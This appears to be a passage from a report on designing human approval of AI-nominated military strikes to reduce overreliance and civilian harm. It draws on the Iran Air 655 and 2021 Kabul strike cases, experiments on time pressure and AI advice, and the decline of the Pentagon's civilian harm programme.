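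Another approach is to show only part of the AI's reasoning, so that people have to complete it themselves. Sander de Jong and colleagues studied such partial explanations in 2025 in two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants. According to *AI Watchdog*, people relied on wrong answers less when they saw a partial AI solution than when they had no explanation, but seeing the complete solution helped more. Leaving gaps for people to fill may therefore be worse than giving them everything they need to check the answer.

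*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An approver can easily check "left hand empty" if the screen links it to a frame with the hand marked, but to check "movement inconsistent with a civilian" he would need to know how civilians in that village usually move. The evidence for a strike should be as easy to check as the evidence against it.

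### An automated critic

With a display, the approver chooses which interpretations to examine, and he may never select "surrendering". An automated critic could respond to every nomination, without being asked, with an objection such as "His hands have been out of view for 11 seconds, and he dropped something before that."

In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested critics of this kind, built on large language models, with groups that made decisions using an AI's recommendations. Some critics argued against the AI's recommendation and others against the group's majority view. Some could hold a conversation, while others only posted their objections. They found evidence that critics of the AI's recommendation could help groups rely on the AI more appropriately, generally without a large increase in perceived workload. This suggests that the objections on a strike screen should challenge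 the nomination rather than the approver.

Later work looks more closely at unequal power within groups, which matters when a junior approver doubts a strike his commander wants. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes an AI devil's advocate to support people in the minority, and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) examines counterarguments and mediation.

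In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But junior participants described the agent's effect on decisions as subtle, and one saw no point in spending the extra energy if the outcome stayed the same. Based on interviews, the paper hypothesizes that moderate criticism from the agent could improve decisions, while too much could overload people until they stop using it, but it did not measure where that threshold lies.

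Research on human groups gives another reason for caution about automated critics. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement was also better at countering a group's preference for information that supports its existing view. An approver knows that an automated critic would have objected whatever the video showed, so he has good reason to discount its objection.

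If the critic objects equally strongly to every nomination, an objection is just as likely for a lawful target as for a protected person. The ratio in the weight-of-evidence formula is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the objection gives the approver no evidence either way. Reading 1,000 such objections for ten seconds each would still take him almost three hours. After a few hundred that gave him no reason to reject a strike, he would probably skip the one that mentioned a white cloth.

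The critic must therefore be able to report that it found nothing significant, and must reserve its strongest objections for the few cases that deserve them. But this brings back the problem of an approver who relaxes whenever there is no alert.

A more basic weakness is that the critic may repeat the original mistake. If it receives only the detector's labels, it can't check whether the "rifle" is a crutch. Access to the video would help, but a critic trained on similar footage may make the same error. A language model can also invent a detail, so the software should reject any objection that doesn't point to a particular frame or to missing evidence. Of the two, missing evidence, such as hands out of view, is easier for software to report.

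### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed it was an F-14 fighter. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that they concluded it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. The airliner was actually climbing in a civilian air corridor.

The ship's AEGIS system had collected accurate data, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). An operator had detected a military identification signal and announced an F-14. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the signal came from a plane on the ground. Once the crew had the label, much of the contrary evidence lost its force:

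| Evidence | What happened to it | Why it was not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| The plane was climbing | An operator reported that it was descending | It could still have attacked from that height |
| It sent a civilian signal | The crew knew that Iranian military planes sent both kinds | An attacker could use a civilian signal as cover |
| It was inside a corridor 20 miles wide | The captain thought 3 or 4 miles off the centre line was unusual | An attacker could fly in the corridor too |
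| It was a commercial flight | A sailor checked the timetable and found no match | The flight was late, and the time zones differed |

One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the command centre challenged the F-14 label. Three others supported the report of falling altitude, though it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display. He also wanted vital data separated from the rest so commanders would not have to shift their attention between screens. Displaying the trend directly would have contradicted the spoken report without anyone having to argue with the operator.

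Crowe doubted that correct altitude information alone would have changed the outcome. The sensors gave no clear sign that the plane was not an F-14, the plane did not answer warnings, and the ship was already fighting Iranian boats. The captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and he decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the plane was descending. Crowe was defending the crew and concluded that the captain had acted reasonably, but his point about the other evidence is fair.

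The default also mattered. Before anyone called the plane an F-14, the crew had designated it "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe thought they would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label. With that default, contrary evidence had to prove the plane harmless, not just raise doubt. An approver watching a man through a drone's camera is usually in no danger himself, so his screen can default to refusal, which would allow evidence that only raises doubt to stop the strike.

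### Eight hours in Kabul

The people involved in the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 had much more time. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members at the city's airport. A US strike cell in Qatar followed a white car for about eight hours and made a series of assumptions from the available intelligence, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

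Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. He attributed it to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The full report is classified, so the public account is based on his briefing.

Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* lists some of the behaviour that seemed to confirm the threat: driving a common type of car, handing over a bag and filling water containers in a place short of water. An aid worker might do each of these almost as often as a bomber. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that the person being watched is a bomber start at 1 to 50, and that each of four such observations is 1.2 times as likely for a bomber.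 Together they roughly double the odds, which raises the probability to about 4 percent. If the team instead treats each observation as three times as likely for a bomber, it will put the probability at 62 percent, so it can become much more confident over eight hours of watching without having learned much.

Investigators also found physical evidence of a child in video from two minutes before the launch, according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The Washington Times (2021) reports that Said told reporters analysts could easily have missed it. The investigators knew what to look for and could replay the footage, while the strike cell was watching for a bomber.

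Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that Said's review recommended placing people with the strike team to question its conclusions. Eight hours was long enough that such a red team could have asked how an aid worker's day would look different from a bomber's, or assigned someone to look only for children. It's impossible to know whether this would have prevented the strike.

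A red team can do more than an automated critic because it can demand another camera angle or phone someone who knows the neighbourhood. But if its members have to object to everything, the strike team will learn to discount them, as it would routine software warnings. They should make their own assessment, preferably from the raw intelligence and before they learn what the strike team believes, and object only when they disagree. Working this way also distinguishes them from a second approver, who answers the same question as the first and may see only the same screen.

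The red team most needs the power to halt a strike when the strike team is confident. If the red team can only advise, the people it is trying to correct decide whether its advice is good enough. If it can halt the strike, its objection stands until a commander overrules it, on the same terms as an approver's refusal. Some delays will be mistakes, and a few may let a real attacker escape. A force could limit the power to strikes where nobody is in immediate danger. The strike team should not decide when that exception applies, though, because in Kabul it sincerely believed that people were in immediate danger.

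### The American plan and its decline

In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The fifth objective was to reduce target misidentification and cognitive biases, partly through red teams. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the plan described red teaming as an independent function that would sometimes be a deliberate step in targeting. The Inspector General's summary does not mention any power for red teams to halt a strike.

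Some of this reached military units. The Army reopened a school for red-team training and held its first course from August to October 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command developed training on cognitive bias and ordered units to include it in mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment. Both measures are meant to change how people think, but neither gives a red team the authority to halt a strike.

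The plan also required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff put standard terms into its doctrine, but the inspector general found this inadequate because doctrine is only advisory. The Joint Staff had also not set the level of confidence a commander needs before treating a target as positively identified, which it said the plan had not required. Without such a standard, a commander can still say the evidence is strong enough after a red team has shown that it is weak.

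In February 2025, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army proposed closing or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported the work. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the programme had already stopped. In May 2026, the inspector general reported that the steering committee had not met between December 2024 and September 2025, and that the centre had lost many of its staff and leaders. By the end of September 2025, the department had fully implemented none of the 11 objectives. The Army had stopped paying for red-team instructors, and the Joint Staff said it was exploring other training with a university centre in Albany.

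The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with the civilian harm policy that federal law requires it to have, and recommended a plan to ensure compliance. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for one and pointed out that the centre still had full-time staff. The Joint Staff also disputed several findings.

Others thought the report too mild. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called it a "whitewash" (The Intercept, 2026). He was one of more than 30 people pushed out of the centre, and later told The Intercept that what remained of it had little or no influence on operations. An analysis in Just Security questions the political independence of the inspector general's office but says that many findings match earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict. Part of the programme may yet return, according to Defense One's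 *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

The loss of staff and data also makes it harder to learn from later strikes. On the day the inspector general's report came out, the US commander overseeing the war in Iran said that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept points out that the military had stopped funding a database that could help with such checks. No public account of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has established what the approvers saw or whether AI played a part. A better display or a red team might have helped if the approvers had evidence of a school on their screens and overlooked it. If the evidence never reached them, the fault lay earlier, in how the force collected and updated its information.

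## How the measures perform under time pressure

An approver needs time to notice evidence of a school on his screen. Many of the experiments described so far let people work at their own pace, but a nomination may arrive while soldiers are under fire or while twenty other nominations are waiting. A useful measure may then take too long, or the approver may rush through it.

### Who sets the deadline

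*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between time pressure that the situation imposes and time pressure that commanders create by demanding a faster pace. Nuclear early warning is its example of the first, since a missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch. For the second, it uses Gaza. Unnamed sources told +972 Magazine that software had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and one complained that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". These are allegations, like those about Lavender, but the distinction is useful even if they are inaccurate.

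One way to tell whether the enemy or the approver's own force set a deadline is to ask what could happen if the approver took another minute. If a machine gunner is firing at a patrol, someone on the patrol may die. The enemy set that deadline, and a designer can only help the approver use the seconds he has. If a commander wants 100 strikes by midnight, he may get 90. The force set that deadline and can remove it by adding approvers, sending fewer nominations or dropping the quota. Some deadlines depend on both sides. A fighter who is about to drive out of range limits the time available, but the force decides whether it can accept his escape.

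Faster software doesn't necessarily give approvers more time. Amoroso and his colleagues point out that high average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular detection is right, so someone has to check it, and checking may use up the time the software saved. The force may also use the saved time to nominate more targets. Suppose a team has six minutes, and searching by hand takes five, which leaves one minute to check a nomination. Software that searches in ten seconds leaves almost six minutes to check one nomination, but if it produces six, each gets just under a minute, about the same as with the manual search.

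### A first answer with a clock running

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, by Swaroop and colleagues, most directly tests how a deadline affects the designs' performance. In the second experiment, 316 people recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. Some aliens had two correct medicines, one better than the other. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60 percent of cases, a correct but inferior one in 20 percent and a wrong one in 20 percent.

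Some participants worked without a clock. The others saw one timer for the whole 20-minute session and another that counted down 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange and then red. They could keep working after the 60-second countdown reached zero, so the pressure came only from seeing it.

| Design | Overreliance, no clock → clock | Seconds per case | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 |
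| Advice shown first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Advice after a first answer | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice before answering accepted significantly more bad recommendations than people who answered first. The order made no significant difference when there was no time pressure. This supports having approvers judge first when they are in a hurry. But answering first took 14 seconds longer per case, about a third more. In a 20-minute session, a person could handle about 22 cases by answering first, compared with about 29 by seeing the advice first.

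Under time pressure, overreliance was 15 points lower among people who answered before seeing the AI's advice, but their accuracy was about the same. The AI gave bad advice in 40 percent of cases, so the 15-point difference affects only about 6 cases in 100. In those cases, people who rejected the advice still had to find the best medicine themselves, and people without AI scored only 0.51 under time pressure.

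The scoring also reduced the benefit, because an inferior medicine earned half a point. If three of the six cases involved inferior medicines and three involved wrong ones, following the advice in all six would earn 1.5 points, and answering as well as people without AI would earn about 3. The gain is about 1.5 points per 100 cases, or 0.015 on the accuracy score, too small for this experiment to detect. Rejecting the AI slightly more often when it was right would cancel that gain.

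A strike approver can only approve or reject, so an approver who rejects a wrong nomination has made the right decision. In the queue of 1,000 nominations with 20 protected persons, a fall in overreliance from 59 to 44 percent would spare three more protected persons. If approvers also rejected just 1 percent more of the lawful strikes, they would make about 10 more false rejections. Their overall accuracy would then fall, because they would add more errors than the three they avoided.

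Swaroop and his colleagues conclude that showing advice first gives the better trade-off between accuracy and time under pressure. That is sensible for work in which all errors are about equally serious, but errors in strikes are not. The study's puzzles also put all the necessary information on the screen, unlike a strike.

Their first experiment suggests that people can keep rushing after time pressure ends. The 159 participants worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without time pressure, and once they had worked under it, they stayed fast when it was removed. The experiment covered a single session, so it doesn't show that a rushed night would affect an approver's work the following week. But a force that tests approvers on a quiet morning should find out what they were doing just before the test.

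### Deadlines of a few seconds

In the airport screening experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray of luggage. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, the shorter limit lowered performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after their own inspection, the shorter limit lowered performance only for people working alone.

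This second result also favours judging first, with a time limit closer to what an approver under fire might face. But people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The benefit may also depend on having a good aid, and a surrender detector may not be one.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) used a task that resembles checking a nominated person's identity. They showed 129 people pairs of face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants decided whether both photographs showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers had told them, correctly, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

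On average, the system's answer raised accuracy from 65 to 79 percent. Final accuracy was nearly the same at all three durations, from 77.6 percent at 2 seconds to 79.8 percent at 10. People changed their answer in 17.7 percent of cases at 2 seconds and 14.8 percent at 10. Their first answers were worse when they were hurried, so the system disagreed with them more often, which could explain the extra changes without greater deference.

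Wrong advice from the system cut accuracy by 44 percent from its initial level at 2 seconds and by 31 percent at 10 seconds. The difference was not statistically significant, but each participant saw only two wrong answers at each duration, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The faces had also disappeared by the time the advice arrived, as the pictures had in Holbrook's drone simulation, so participants could not look again.

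A reliable aid can keep performance high under time pressure even when people search less carefully. Hua and her colleagues describe an experiment with medical images in which a highly reliable aid offset the effect of time pressure on performance, but people who were both hurried and aided searched less of each image. Their results would stay good until the aid made a mistake that only a thorough search would catch. A method used by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* could show whether approvers also search less. Participants had to uncover each X-ray with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much they inspected before deciding.

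When people chose between accepting and rejecting advice, a shorter time limit reduced their ability to catch errors. Tatasciore and Loft had people assign uncrewed vehicles to missions in 25 or 12 seconds (*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*). Participants detected fewer of the aid's errors with the shorter limit, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

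Tatasciore and Loft also examined whether transparency, which means giving the operator more of the information behind a recommendation, could offset this effect. In a similar task, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that it made people better at telling good advice from bad, sped up their correct decisions and lowered their perceived workload. A well-designed line of evidence on a strike screen may therefore save the approver time even though it gives him more to read, for example by pointing him to the frame in which the man dropped his rifle.

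Time pressure may not always strengthen a machine's influence, however. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2025), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. They aligned more closely with the AI's estimate when it matched their own mistake, but time pressure appeared to weaken this effect, possibly because they paid less attention to the AI. With so few experts, the result is only suggestive.

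### Soldiers under time pressure

Salatino and her colleagues ran one of the few experiments that combine soldiers, drone attacks, AI advice and a deadline. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators, who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. The rest were dilemmas in which attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure and holding fire could endanger allied troops.

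After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75 without AI advice and 69 with it, and 73 when they had 15 seconds to decide and 71 when they had 4. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and participants felt largely responsible in every condition.

Participants attacked in 96 percent of the justified cases, 2 percent of the unjustified ones and 60 percent of the dilemmas. The paper reports no effect of time pressure or AI advice on these rates, although the researchers had expected haste to make participants rely more on the AI. The paper also does not report how often participants accepted wrong advice.

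An unchanged attack rate doesn't rule out overreliance either. Suppose an operator would attack in 60 of 100 dilemmas without AI advice. If the AI's advice reverses 10 of his decisions to attack and 10 of his decisions to hold fire, he still attacks in 60, although 20 of his decisions have changed. To measure overreliance, the experiment would have needed cases where the right answer was known and the AI's advice was wrong.

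The same group's *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) examined whether an AI's apparent morality affects people's moral decisions. According to the preprint, cadets again played drone operators weighing the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. The group concluded that the AI's behaviour influenced the cadets' moral decisions, and the cadets said they felt less responsible when working with either of the two AIs. In the difficult cases, an indirect measure of their sense of control rose. An approver's account of his responsibility may therefore be a poor guide to how involved he was in the decision.

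*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a later field study, gives more detail on how advice changes a recorded judgment. For three months, 62 American cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After their first choice, their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and they could choose again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead.

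The first advice changed the choices of 30 cadets, almost half of them. Robots and humans were about equally persuasive. When the adviser reversed its recommendation, 28 of the 30 changed again, and 16 ended up with their original choice. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes weren't errors, and the study had no control group that chose again without advice. Still, the changes show that cadets may abandon a recorded judgment for the latest recommendation. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together, which would also keep the last argument from having an advantage.

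That comparison did not include time pressure, but an older experiment on strike planning did. Participants matched missiles to missions, and the requirements became more urgent near the end. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) found that planners used the automation more often under pressure but did not significantly change their problem-solving strategies. People who use a tool more often do not necessarily accept its mistakes, so this too is only indirect evidence of overreliance.

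Armed forces could run better tests, even with senior officers. *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making* (Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella, 1998) studied 29 top Israeli Air Force commanders in 74 simulated sessions in which they sent aircraft to intercept intruders. A similar simulator could show approvers recorded drone footage, including surrenders that the software had mislabelled, and give them either 15 seconds or 2 minutes to decide.

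### A budget for 30 seconds

Suppose the approver has 30 seconds to judge a nomination before the chance to strike is gone. The times below are rough guesses for a trained approver.

| Step | Seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the live video with the label hidden | 10 | 10 |
| Mark the hands and weapon, and record a status | 6 | 16 |
| Read the label, the age of the image and the strongest evidence against the strike | 5 | 21 |
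| Look at the live video again and decide | 4 | 25 |
| Margin for a slow connection or a wrong click | 5 | 30 |

A 30-second limit leaves time for short versions of several measures. The approver makes a judgment first, then answers the most important checklist questions and sees some contrary evidence. A second approver can do the same in parallel, which adds no time as long as a single refusal blocks the strike. If nobody has approved the nomination within the 30 seconds, it expires.

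Ten seconds may be enough to see that a man has raised his arms, but deciding whether a man on the ground is wounded or hiding may take minutes. An approver who has only ten seconds for that decision has to record "cannot tell" and refuse the strike. The West Point cadets had only 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, but they only had to compare a few known shapes with a guide.

The fuller versions of the measures do not fit in the 30-second window. A 60-second dwell time is twice that long, and participants who used the full evidence display to judge house prices needed about 90 seconds per house. These versions can be used only at the planning stage or when the approver has more time.

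| Measure | Within 30 seconds | Before the mission | When more time is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Ten seconds of live video | Rules on who may shorten the wait | A minute or more of live video |
| Judging first | One recorded answer | Practice with feedback | Written reasons for changing an answer |
| Confidence display | Age of the image, visibility of the hands | Tests of the detector in similar conditions | The detector's record in similar conditions |
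| Checklist | Hands, weapon and status | Legal rulings on what counts as surrender | All five questions |
| Second person | Parallel judgment, one refusal blocks | Staffing and training | Another camera angle or a third approver |
| Contrary evidence | One line linked to a frame | Red-team review of identity | The case for each interpretation |

Planning works best for facts that change slowly. A red team can spend a day checking whether a phone really belongs to a militia commander, and a lawyer can decide in advance how to treat a man who waves a shirt at a drone. But planners can't know on Monday whether the commander will be wounded on Thursday, so the planning file should leave his present status blank. Otherwise, an approver who sees five signatures on the file may assume that the signers settled this question too.

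The budget also assumes that the approver is free when the nomination appears. Suppose 60 nominations an hour arrive at random times for one approver, and each takes him 25 seconds. With a 30-second limit, he can start at most 5 seconds late and still complete every step. About one nomination in four would then expire because he was busy with another. A second approver sharing the queue would reduce this to about one in 20, so these expiries result from the force's staffing, even if the enemy set the time limit. If two people have to judge every nomination, the force would need four approvers to achieve the same rate.

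### Keeping fuller checks for doubtful cases

If a force can't check every nomination thoroughly, it could reserve the fuller measures for the cases that need them most, which may also be the ones that allow more time. An approver usually has to act fast because someone is shooting, and a man who is shooting is not hors de combat. A man lying still beside his rifle is much harder to judge but will often still be there in two minutes. He may be waiting to ambush a patrol, in which case the strike is urgent too, but fuller checks and urgent strikes will conflict less often than one might expect.

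Swaroop and his colleagues found some evidence for selective use. One group in their second experiment received a random mix of questions with no advice, advice before they answered and advice after they answered. The researchers divided participants into those who accepted more bad advice and those who accepted less. Under time pressure, those who accepted more got 55 percent of hard questions right when the advice came first and 70 percent when they answered first. Those who accepted less did about equally well either way. Participants' tendency to accept bad advice in the first half of the session also predicted their tendency in the second.

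This was an exploratory analysis, so the finding needs to be confirmed in another experiment. If it holds for approvers, a command could use planted test cases to find those who accept too many wrong nominations, and require them to always answer first. The command would have to avoid treating this requirement as a punishment, because that would give approvers a reason to hide their doubts.

Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a system could estimate the difficulty of a question from the AI's uncertainty. Using this estimate to choose how carefully a strike is checked would fail in some of the most dangerous cases. A man surrendering with his rifle above his head would get only the quick check, because the detector would be highly confident that he is armed. So would anyone the detector confidently mislabelled in an unfamiliar scene.

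Suppose a force has time to give a fuller check to 100 of the 1,000 nominations in the queue. A quick look catches half the protected persons, and a fuller check catches 90 percent. The number of nominations each trigger selects is invented for illustration.

| How the force chooses 100 nominations | Protected persons among them | Protected persons caught in all |
|---|---|---|
| No fuller checks | n/a | 10 of 20 |
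| At random | 2 | about 11 |
| Lowest machine confidence | 5 | 12 |
| Visible signs of doubt | 14 | about 16 |

The signs of doubt could include hidden hands, an old image, a nearby explosion, or a man who has stopped moving since the system nominated him. Software can miss these signs too. In a dusty battle, far more than 100 nominations might qualify, and the force would need more approvers or fewer nominations.

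The approver's own doubt is another possible trigger. In Hua's experiment, people who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer in 33 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent of cases when they had answered "definitely". An approver who marks his first judgment as a guess could therefore get a second look at the video before he sees the label. But people who answered "definitely" were right only 74 percent of the time, so the check would miss many mistakes. The same problem arises if approvers choose when to open more information, an arrangement that *Adaptable Automation Transparency* examines with 73 students. An approver who is sure he has seen a rifle has little reason to open anything else.

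Using a fuller check in only some cases may also change how approvers treat the rest. In Swaroop's experiment without a clock, people who received a mixture of designs accepted more bad advice when the advice came first than people who always received the advice first. This effect did not appear under time pressure, when overreliance was already high. On a quiet day, the absence of a fuller check might reassure approvers, just as a short wait could.

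A force could counter this by adding 20 fuller checks a day on nominations chosen at random from the other 900, and telling approvers that it does so. These checks would also help show what the trigger misses, though slowly. With 6 protected persons left among the 900, the random checks would include one of them, on average, only about once every seven or eight days.
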